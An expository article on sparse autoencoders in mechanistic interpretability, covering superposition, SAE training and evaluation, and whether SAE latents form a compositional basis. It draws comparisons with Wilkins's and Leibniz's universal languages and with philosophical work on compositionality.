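# Interpretability features as a compositional basis, and how the basis is chosen

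## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers break the network's internal activity into parts, called features, that a person can understand separately, and then combine those features to explain or change the network's behaviour. Since 2023 they have often looked for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few items from a long learned list.

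The scheme resembles the seventeenth-century project of John Wilkins and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who hoped to build all concepts from a fixed set of primitive ones. Rudolf Carnap attempted something similar for the concepts of science in the twentieth century. Such a set is worth having only if its members are simple and together cover everything, and if there is some reason to prefer it to rival sets. Whether the parts that SAEs find meet these conditions is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends on what an SAE computes.

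### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Vision models do the same for patches of an image. Most current language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on MLP activations, on the residual stream, or on both.

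A neuron is one coordinate of the activation in a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that this step singles out the coordinate axes, so there is at least some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something. There is no such reason for the coordinates of word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words. One could transform the whole embedding space and undo the transformation in the next layer, which would change the coordinates entirely but leave the model's outputs the same.

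Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as curves in an image, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

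### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis proposes a different unit. On this hypothesis each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may run across many neurons at once, and the network represents several features together by adding their directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis concerns only how features combine into the activation, so the network may compute the features from the text with any nonlinear function.

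A 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces small components along the directions of other features, as though they were weakly active too. Researchers call this interference. If each feature is absent from most inputs, features are seldom active at the same time, and interference does little harm.

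Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. They compressed a list of synthetic feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and trained the network to recover the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, weighting errors on important features more heavily. With two dimensions and five features that were usually present, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in the same two dimensions. In trials with 20 features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more intricate arrangements. A version without the final ReLU never stored extra features, because it could not filter out the interference. They showed that superposition can happen, but thought it "very unclear" how much carries over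 to real networks.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that a model uses superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training will favour the polysemantic neuron.

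### What an SAE computes

If activations really are sparse sums of directions, their sparsity makes it possible in principle to recover the directions from the activations alone, even though there are more unknown coefficients than coordinates to determine them. But the exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that needs little enough compute to run on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself, with its much simpler machinery, could never access.

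An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$, subtracts a learned offset $b_d$, multiplies by a matrix $W_e$, adds a second offset $b_e$ and applies ReLU:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The result $z$ is the code, a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than the activation has dimensions. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

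$$\hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. It has length one, and the latent adds it to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's value. The columns together form the dictionary. People often loosely call the dictionary a basis, but it has more directions than dimensions, so it cannot give every activation exactly one set of coefficients, as a strict basis does.

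Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and poorer reconstructions. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a latent or whether the network uses it.

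A toy SAE with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. Let $b_d$ be zero and let the activation be (3, 4).

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder offset | Result for (3, 4) | After ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −2 | −3 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The code is (0, 0, 4.9) and the reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda$ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.98, so the total loss is 0.99. Two other codes reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, so their loss is just the penalty. The code (3, 4, 0), which uses the first two latents, has a loss of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, and the code (0, 0, 5) has a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The penalty therefore gives the single-latent code a lower loss than the two-latent code, although both fit the activation equally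 well. It also makes the loss lower at 4.9 than at the accurate value of 5.

That last effect, a pull of every value towards zero, was one reason for Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, to abandon the penalty. Their version, developed at OpenAI, fixes the number of active latents instead:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In the toy case with $k$ = 1, the encoder gives −1, 1 and 5, TopK keeps the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. Researchers can set the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. But TopK also makes the latents depend on one another, since a latent drops out whenever $k$ others have larger values. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*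 (2025) studied an SAE with $k$ = 64 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training, the researchers replaced TopK with JumpReLU, which keeps any value above a threshold, so that they could compute each latent independently.

With either kind of sparsity, an SAE can have a low loss without learning a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would reveal no structure. Large SAEs also tend to waste capacity because many of their latents stop activating. This happened to up to 90 per cent of latents in some of Gao and colleagues' runs without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent in their largest SAE with countermeasures, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

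### Features and latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the SAE learns. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reserve "feature" for a concept on which the network operates, and call a learned SAE direction a "latent", which may or may not encode a feature. Without this distinction, the claim that SAEs find a network's features would be true by definition.

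"Feature" is harder to define than "latent", since anyone with a trained SAE can list its latents. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and tentatively favoured defining features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron.

### The 2023 study

Sharkey and colleagues had already applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues reached similar results in parallel, but Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave the first very detailed demonstration of the method. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 of which never activated in 100 million examples. Larger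 dictionaries tended to divide one latent into several more specific ones (feature splitting), and SAEs trained on a second transformer with a different random initialization gave similar but not identical latents.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which its value exceeded 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic was an easy case, as the authors admit, because a computer can recognise the script from its characters. For a broader comparison, one author scored a sample of neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

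Thousands of latents are too many for people to read through this way, so a language model usually writes the labels. Bricken and colleagues showed Anthropic's model Claude 2 up to 49 text snippets with varying values of a latent and asked for a short explanation. In a fresh session, they gave Claude only the explanation and asked it to predict the latent's values on 60 more snippets. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a simpler method in which the labelling model compares texts with high and low values and names what the high-value texts share.

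Automatic labels for latents can score higher than they should. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scores well. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and found that its latents had a higher median score for automatic labels than those from the original transformer. Many of these latents responded to a single token, which is simple to label. A high score shows little more than that a latent's activity is easy to put into words.

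Interventions give better evidence of what a latent does. Because the decoder works by addition, a researcher can remove latent $i$ by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the activation and then running the rest of the network. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. In steering, the researcher instead sets a latent to a high value and lets the model generate text. Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value while a model counted from 1 to 10, and they report that the output matched the labels across their steering experiments. Anthropic later used the same technique to make a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. SAE training does not use these downstream effects, so checking whether they match a latent's label is a real test of the label.

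It was less clear how much of the network the latents account for. When the 4,096-latent SAE's reconstructions replaced the true MLP activations, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent. These percentages overstate how well the SAE performs, because the baseline is a model with the activations set to zero, which predicts very badly. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2 per cent on the corresponding measure, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

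### Use and doubt in 2026

SAEs are still widely used. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a way to discover concepts nobody specified in advance, but acknowledge that simpler methods have outperformed them at detecting or steering towards a known concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise the strongest doubts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze parts of SAEs at random values, or kept them close to those values, and these SAEs still scored close to fully trained ones on standard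 tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

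## What a compositional basis would have to be

If a partly random SAE can score almost as well as a trained one, such scores cannot show whether latents are good building blocks. To judge that, we first need to know what makes a set of building blocks good. Researchers who treat features as a compositional basis take "basis" from linear algebra and "compositional" from the study of language, often using both words more loosely than those fields do.

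### Bases and dictionaries

In linear algebra, a basis of a space is a set of vectors whose weighted sums reach every point, where removing any vector would leave some points out of reach. Each point then has exactly one set of coefficients. Every basis of a plane has two vectors, so three vectors in a plane can form a dictionary but not a basis.

Take three vectors of length one, at 120 degrees to one another:

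$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

They sum to zero, so adding the same constant $c$ to all three coefficients leaves the result unchanged:

$$(a_1+c)\,d_1+(a_2+c)\,d_2+(a_3+c)\,d_3 = a_1d_1+a_2d_2+a_3d_3$$

The coefficients (3, 1, 0), (4, 2, 1) and (2, 0, −1) therefore all describe the same point, roughly (2.5, 0.87). Choosing the sparsest code narrows the options to (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, −1) and (0, −2, −3), which each have two non-zero entries. ReLU rules out negative values, which leaves (3, 1, 0). A method that allowed negative values and used the L1 penalty would choose (2, 0, −1), because its absolute values sum to 3, compared with 4 for (3, 1, 0). The code therefore depends on both the dictionary and the rule for choosing among codes.

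A strict basis removes this freedom but leaves the choice of basis open. The point (3, 1) has coefficients 3 and 1 in the basis (1, 0), (0, 1), and coefficients 2 and 1 in the basis (1, 1), (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to depend on what the vectors stand for. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has to work out both how the memory divides into variables and what each variable means. He is dissatisfied with defining a feature as any function of the input, because a "car and cat detector" would then be as much a feature as a car detector. If (1, 0) stood for cars and (0, 1) for cats, (1, 1) would be such a mixture.

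### Four senses of "compositional"

Calling features compositional can mean that their directions add. Under this view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, an activation that represents a yellow shovel contains the direction for "yellow" plus the direction for "shovel". An SAE's decoder adds feature directions by construction.

It can also mean that codes combine as a union. If some latents are active for "yellow" and others for "shovel", then exactly those latents should be active for "yellow shovel". This depends on the encoder, and it can fail even when activations add perfectly. In the toy SAE with three latents, latents 1 and 3 are active for the activation (3, 0), and latents 2 and 3 are active for (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), for which only latent 3 is active. Bolik and colleagues point out that TopK SAEs cannot meet the condition when both parts already use their full quota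 of active latents.

A further reading of "compositional" is that the effects of latents on the network's behaviour add. Removing two latents together should then change the output by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. This does not follow from the addition of directions, because the rest of the network is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU($a + b - 1$), where $a$ and $b$ are contributions from two latents and both equal 1, so the neuron's value is 1. Removing either latent lowers the value by 1, but removing both also lowers it by 1 instead of 2. This difference is an interaction, and experiments are needed to measure how large such interactions are in real models.

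Finally, the claim can mean that the same parts recombine in new cases, which philosophers call systematicity. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to their 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. In a systematic dictionary, the latents that represent "yellow" in "yellow shovel" and "bucket" in "red bucket" would also represent them in "yellow bucket", even if that phrase never appeared in the SAE's training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of compositionality consider such regularities limited and explain them in other ways.

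Addition alone cannot distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, because the directions for "John", "loves" and "the girl" have the same sum in either order. The union of their codes is also the same. The representation must also record who loves whom. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition*, warn that a search for semantically meaningful vectors might miss this information. Some networks may use vectors as identifiers that link the parts of a relation, much as a reference number links two records, and such a vector would have no meaning in terms of the input or output.

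### Composition and superposition

Researchers often call a representation distributed when it spreads one item over several neurons. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. He illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from Thorpe's 1989 paper on neural codes.

Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes. A local code has one on-off neuron for each of them. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and a green square activates two of them. A dense code uses only four neurons and assigns each coloured shape one of their 16 on-off patterns, which is superposition at its maximum. All three codes identify any single coloured shape, but they differ in what a later neuron can easily read from them. A neuron reading the local code can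 pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, using only a weighted sum and a threshold. It cannot do this with the compositional code, because the sums for the two wanted items add up to the same total as the sums for the two unwanted ones, so the wanted items cannot both be above the threshold while the unwanted ones are below it. With the dense code, a weighted sum and a threshold cannot even pick out most single colours or shapes.

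Olah also uses the local code as a warning about linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to test whether a property is present. A probe for "red" would work on the local code, even though the code has no unit for red. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the property as a building block.

Composition and superposition use the same limited capacity, so more of one leaves less room for the other. A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $m$ neurons can hold only $m$ such features. If no two features ever occur together, each needs just one pattern, and $m$ neurons can hold about $2^m$ of them. For example, four neurons can hold four freely combining features or 16 mutually exclusive ones.

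The two strategies can mix if combinations are rare. Twenty features that combine freely have over a million combinations, but if at most two are active at once, there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, fewer than the 256 patterns of eight neurons. Eight neurons therefore have enough patterns to give each combination its own, though reading the features back out takes a nonlinear step. In one of Thorpe's codes, for example, neurons A and B together represent green, D and E together represent square, and each neuron takes part in several features. SAEs are designed for this mixed case, in which a person can study 20 features instead of all their combinations.

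### Measuring how compositional a representation is

Real representations are rarely perfectly compositional or completely arbitrary. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a graded measure called tree reconstruction error (TRE). It applies when someone already knows how each input $x$ divides into parts, for instance "yellow shovel" into "yellow" and "shovel". The evaluator chooses a distance $\delta$ and a combining rule $*$, gives each primitive part $p$ an adjustable vector $\eta_p$, and builds the larger expressions from these vectors:

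$$\hat f_\eta(p)=\eta_p,\qquad \hat f_\eta(\langle d,d'\rangle)=\hat f_\eta(d)*\hat f_\eta(d')$$

The evaluator then finds the vectors that bring these constructions as close as possible to the network's actual representations $f(x_i)$, where $d_i$ is the division of $x_i$ into parts. The distance that remains is the TRE:

$$\eta^{*}=\arg\min_\eta \sum_i \delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_\eta(d_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{TRE}(x_i)=\delta\big(f(x_i),\hat f_{\eta^{*}}(d_i)\big)$$

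The TRE of a dataset is the average TRE of its inputs. Suppose two networks represent each of four phrases by a single number, the combining rule is addition, and the distance is the squared difference.

| Phrase | Network A | Best sum for A | Network B | Best sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow shovel | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| red shovel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| yellow bucket | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| red bucket | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

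For network A, the values yellow = 3, red = 1, shovel = 2 and bucket = 1 add up to the exact value of every phrase, so the TRE is 0. Network B differs only at "red bucket", but its best-fitting sums are off by 1 for every phrase, so its TRE is 1. Even a TRE of 0 does not determine a unique set of word values. Network A's phrases also fit yellow = 4, red = 2, shovel = 1 and bucket = 0, because raising both colours and lowering both nouns by the same amount leaves every sum unchanged.

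Andreas tested TRE on vectors for two-word phrases, learned from 250 million words of news text. With addition as the composition rule, the phrases with the lowest TRE were "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest were "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg". These extremes make sense, but across all the phrases, the correlation between TRE and human ratings of compositionality was only −0.34.

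A second experiment shows that compositional structure, as measured by a low TRE, is neither enough for good communication nor necessary for handling new cases. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which one network encoded two objects as a string of characters and the other identified them from the string. Addition gives the same result for a green square with a blue triangle as for a green triangle with a blue square, so he used the rule $\theta * \theta' = A\theta + B\theta'$, in which the matrices $A$ and $B$ mark the position of each part. Pairs with lower TRE had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new objects, but they also tended to do worse overall, largely because many of their codes were trivial. One such code used the same message for every input, which left no variation to explain. Two other pairs did about equally well on new objects, scoring 0.61 and 0.59, although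 their TREs were 4.30 and 2.96.

### The triviality argument

TRE means little unless the evaluator restricts the combining function. Andreas points out that one could define "yellow" $*$ "shovel" as whatever vector the network assigns to "yellow shovel", do the same for every other pair, and reach a TRE of zero. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up* (2022), which applies TRE to phrases in language models, therefore considers only a limited family of combining functions.

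Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, had proved a similar result about language. The usual definition of compositionality is that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts. Zadrozny starts from any assignment $m$ of meanings to expressions, however irregular, and constructs a new assignment $\mu$ for which

$$\mu(s\cdot t)=\mu(s)\big(\mu(t)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s)(s)=m(s)$$

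The new meaning of each expression is a lookup table that lists the expression's old meaning and the result of combining the expression with every other one. The table for "high" gives the ordinary sense of height when the next word is "wall" and the sense of open sea when it is "seas". The idiom "high seas" is then compositional by definition, but only because the table lists it as a special case. Zadrozny concludes that the usual definition of compositionality excludes nothing.

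His remedy is to restrict which functions may combine the parts. If a reader builds a decimal numeral by adding digits at the right, the new value is always 10 times the old value plus the new digit. If the reader adds digits at the left, no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer, because a 7 in front of 5 is worth 70 and a 7 in front of 35 is worth 700. The numerals and their values are the same in both cases, so whether a simple rule exists depends on how one divides the numerals into parts.

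Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replies that the ordinary definition does exclude some assignments of meaning, provided the meanings are not changed. An assignment is compositional exactly when replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. Numerals built by adding digits on the left fail this test if leading zeros are allowed, because "5" and "05" have the same value but putting a 7 in front gives 75 and 705. Zadrozny's construction avoids such failures by giving the two parts different new meanings. Westerståhl objects that there is no independent reason for the change, and that it would be much simpler, and work equally well, to pair each expression with its old meaning and call the pair its new meaning. No two expressions would then have the same meaning, so the assignment would always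 pass the test.

Lappin and Zadrozny (2000), in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that the change is unavoidable, because no compositional assignment can give the same meaning to two expressions that behave differently in some context. They also prove that a version of the construction gives the same new meaning to any two expressions that are interchangeable everywhere. They regard preserving the original synonyms as an extra condition that the usual definition doesn't include. The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ over whether the re-encoded meanings still count as the meanings of the language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing Kazmi and Pelletier, adds that a compositional treatment shouldn't be adopted just because it is possible.

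Some re-encodings are worth adopting because, unlike a lookup table, they explain something. If the meaning of a numeral includes its length as well as its value, there is a short rule for adding digits on the left, and the rule explains why "5" and "05" behave differently.

The triviality argument is especially strong for neural networks. Two different phrases almost never produce exactly the same activation, so Westerståhl's test rarely applies, and nearly any network counts as compositional if any combining rule is allowed. An SAE fixes the rule, since its decoder can only add, but it doesn't restrict the parts. The infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues imagined would reconstruct every activation as a sum of one term. A meaningful claim of compositionality therefore has to limit both the rule and the parts.

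### Three phrases

"Kick the bucket" fails the substitution test, because "kick the pail" does not mean to die. The idiom does not recombine either, since "kick the yellow bucket" is about an actual bucket. A printed dictionary lists the idiom as a separate entry, and an SAE could do the same with a latent for dying that is active at the end of the phrase. The activation might still be a sum of directions, but the code would not be the union of the codes for "kick" and "bucket".

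Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE*, with "Starbucks" as their leading example, that an ordinary SAE has two poor options. It can give the company its own latent, which treats a compound as a primitive, or it can use latents for "star" and "coffee", whose sum would be the same in a text that merely mentioned both. Their decoder adds terms that depend on the products of two or three latent values, so "star" and "coffee" together can contribute a direction that neither contributes alone. This does not fully solve the problem, because if the encoder gives the same two latent values to the company and to a text that merely mentions both, the products and the reconstruction are also the same. It is also not obvious that "Starbucks" has "coffee" as a part, since the name contains no word for coffee. Reconstruction error is not enough to choose between PolySAE and ordinary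 SAEs, which had similar errors on the four language models that Koromilas and colleagues tested.

"Yellow shovel" should be an easy case, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues therefore predicted that adding the adjective would add latents and remove none, but their experiments on real models did not confirm this. Even if the latents for "yellow shovel" were exactly the union of those for "yellow" and "shovel", they would not show whether the blade or the handle was yellow, or, in a sentence that also mentioned a red bucket, which object was which colour. A fake shovel is not a shovel, yet the latents for "fake shovel" could also be the union of those for "fake" and "shovel".

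### Four requirements

These cases suggest four requirements for a compositional basis. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it meets the first three.

- Atomic: no unit is a combination of other units in the same set. A dictionary with latents for "yellow", "shovel" and "yellow shovel" fails.
- Complete: the units together cover everything that the network represents. Without this requirement, a code that is the same for every input would pass as perfectly compositional.
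- Unique: any correct method would find the same units, apart from their order and scale. For the units to describe activations unambiguously, each activation must also have only one correct code. The three vectors at 120 degrees violate this second condition unless a further rule selects a code.
- Governed by a simple combining rule: one rule, which the researcher states before the test, predicts the whole from its parts, including parts in new combinations. Zadrozny's numerals show why simplicity matters. If the rule may be a polynomial of any degree, some polynomial fits any finite list of values. If it must be of degree one, three values are enough to determine it, and every further numeral is a test.

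## Universal languages built from primitive concepts

Philosophers and linguists tried to meet these requirements long before neural networks existed. They had to write down their primitives and combining rules, so it is fairly easy to see where each scheme failed. The idea goes back at least to the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull, who combined a short, fixed list of basic terms in his *Ars generalis ultima* (1305). Leibniz acknowledged Llull as an inspiration.

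### Wilkins's classification

John Wilkins was an English clergyman and one of the first secretaries of the Royal Society. In 1662, the society's council prompted him to work on a universal language. He published *An Essay Towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language* in 1668, after the Great Fire of London had destroyed part of the draft. The naturalists John Ray and Francis Willughby helped him, and Ray contributed the section on plants.

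Wilkins chose his primitive concepts by dividing everything people might want to talk about into 40 genera, each genus into differences, and each difference into species. The genus gives a word its first two letters, the difference adds a third, and the species adds a fourth.

| Level | Letters added | Word so far | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus | zi | zi | beasts |
| Difference | t | zit | rapacious beasts of the dog kind |
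| Species | α | zitα | dogs |

Someone who knows the tables can tell from the word alone that a dog is a beast and a predator. But only the genus part of the word keeps its meaning from one word to another. The later letters work as numerals. *t* marks the fifth difference of whichever genus comes before it, and *α* marks the first species. In *deb*, the word for fire, *b* marks the first difference in the genus of elements, while after *zi* it marks the first kind of beast. The reader therefore needs a separate list for each genus, much like the lookup tables in Zadrozny's proof. In effect every species is a primitive, and its spelling only gives its place in the tables. Louis Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012 translation) makes a similar point about the 1661 scheme of George Dalgarno, Wilkins's predecessor. That scheme had 17 classes, and Couturat compares its words to "conventional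 indices or labels".

The spelling also makes mistakes hard to notice. Words that look alike in Wilkins's language tend to mean similar things, so the wrong word may still fit the sentence. Umberto Eco found that Wilkins himself had written *gαde* (barley) where he apparently meant *gαpe* (tulip). Ordinary languages also contain words that differ by one letter, as defenders point out, but "cat" and "cot" mean such different things that the context usually exposes the slip.

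The best-known objection is that the tables themselves are arbitrary. Jorge Luis Borges makes it in his essay *The Analytical Language of John Wilkins*, though he grants that every letter of Wilkins's words is meaningful. Wilkins sorts metals into imperfect, artificial, recremental (filings and rust, for example) and natural. Borges compares this with a Chinese encyclopaedia that may never have existed, and with the Bibliographic Institute of Brussels, which divided the universe into 1,000 parts. Number 262 is the pope, number 294 covers Brahmanism, Buddhism, Shinto and Taoism, and number 179 includes cruelty to animals, duelling and suicide. He concludes that every classification of the universe is arbitrary and conjectural because we do not know what the universe is (Language Log's *A Real Character, and a Philosophical Language* quotes this reason in the original Spanish).

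This reason supports "conjectural" better than "arbitrary". A classification that is a guess can still be better than its rivals if it lets people predict things its makers did not put into it. Wilkins listed the whale among the fishes. Zoologists had good reason to move it to the mammals, because knowing that an animal is a mammal tells you a good deal about its lungs, its blood and how it feeds its young. Borges's charge is stronger against the parts of a scheme that have no such consequences, such as the order of species within a list. For SAE latents, interventions provide a comparable outside test.

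### Leibniz's characteristic numbers

Leibniz learned of Wilkins's book in 1671 and repeatedly said he wanted a Latin translation. According to Couturat, however, he thought Wilkins and Dalgarno had concentrated on international communication when they should have shown how concepts are logically related. His own plan dated from *On the Art of Combinations* (1666). He would analyse every concept until he reached simple ones, give each simple concept a sign, and write complex concepts as combinations of these signs. He called the list of simple concepts the alphabet of human thought. Anyone who had learned this alphabet could read a text in the new language without a dictionary.

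In 1679 Leibniz tried to turn this plan into arithmetic by assigning each simple concept a prime number and each complex concept the product of its parts' numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz* gives his own example, in which "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, so "man", which he defined as "rational animal", is 2 × 3 = 6.

"Every S is P" is true when the number for P evenly divides the number for S. If "animal" is 2 and "man" is 6, then every man is an animal because 2 divides 6, but not every animal is a man because 6 does not divide 2. The same test works for chains of reasoning. If "Greek" is 5, then "Greek man" is 5 × 6 = 30, which is divisible by 6 and therefore by 2, so every Greek man is an animal.

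Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization, so 6 can only mean "rational animal". Unlike the three vectors at 120 degrees, this scheme needs no extra rule to choose among rival codes. One small problem is that 12, or 2 × 2 × 3, would mean "rational animal animal", which should be the same concept as 6. Klaus Glashoff, in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers*, mentions evidence that Leibniz intended to use each prime at most once per concept. Each concept is then a set of simple concepts, and combining two concepts means taking the union of their sets. Ideally, the SAE codes for "yellow shovel" would follow the same rule.

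The scheme ran into trouble with "some" and "no". Leibniz first counted "Some S is P" as true when either number divides the other. If "wise" were 5 and "pious" 7, nobody wise could then be pious, merely because neither concept is part of the other. He replaced this with a rule that "Some S is P" is true when some more specific concept contains both S and P. In numbers, there must be whole numbers $n$ and $m$ for which

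$$n\cdot s = m\cdot p$$

But such $n$ and $m$ always exist, because $n=p$ and $m=s$ will do. Suppose "stone" is 5. Since 30 is a multiple of both 5 and 6, the number for "man", "Some man is a stone" is true and "No man is a stone" is false. The same happens with any two concepts, so every statement of the form "No S is P" is false. This is because a product of primes represents what a concept includes but not what it excludes.

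Leibniz considered using negative numbers for negative concepts, so that "non-man" would be −6, but he soon gave this up. Glashoff explains that the minus signs cancel when two negative concepts combine, so "non-animal" (−2) and "non-rational" (−3) would make 6, which is "man".

His solution was to give each concept two numbers, which he marked with a plus and a minus sign. The signs only distinguish the two numbers, and neither number is actually negative. One can think of the factors of the first number as properties that the concept includes, and the factors of the second as properties that it excludes. The two numbers must have no common factor, so +6 −9 is not allowed, because 3 would be both included and excluded. If S has the numbers $+s\,{-}\sigma$ and P has $+p\,{-}\pi$, the rules are:

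- "Every S is P" is true when $p$ divides $s$ and $\pi$ divides $\sigma$.
- "No S is P" is true when $s$ and $\pi$ have a common factor, or $\sigma$ and $p$ do.
- "Some S is P" is true when "No S is P" is false.
- "Some S is not P" is true when "Every S is P" is false.

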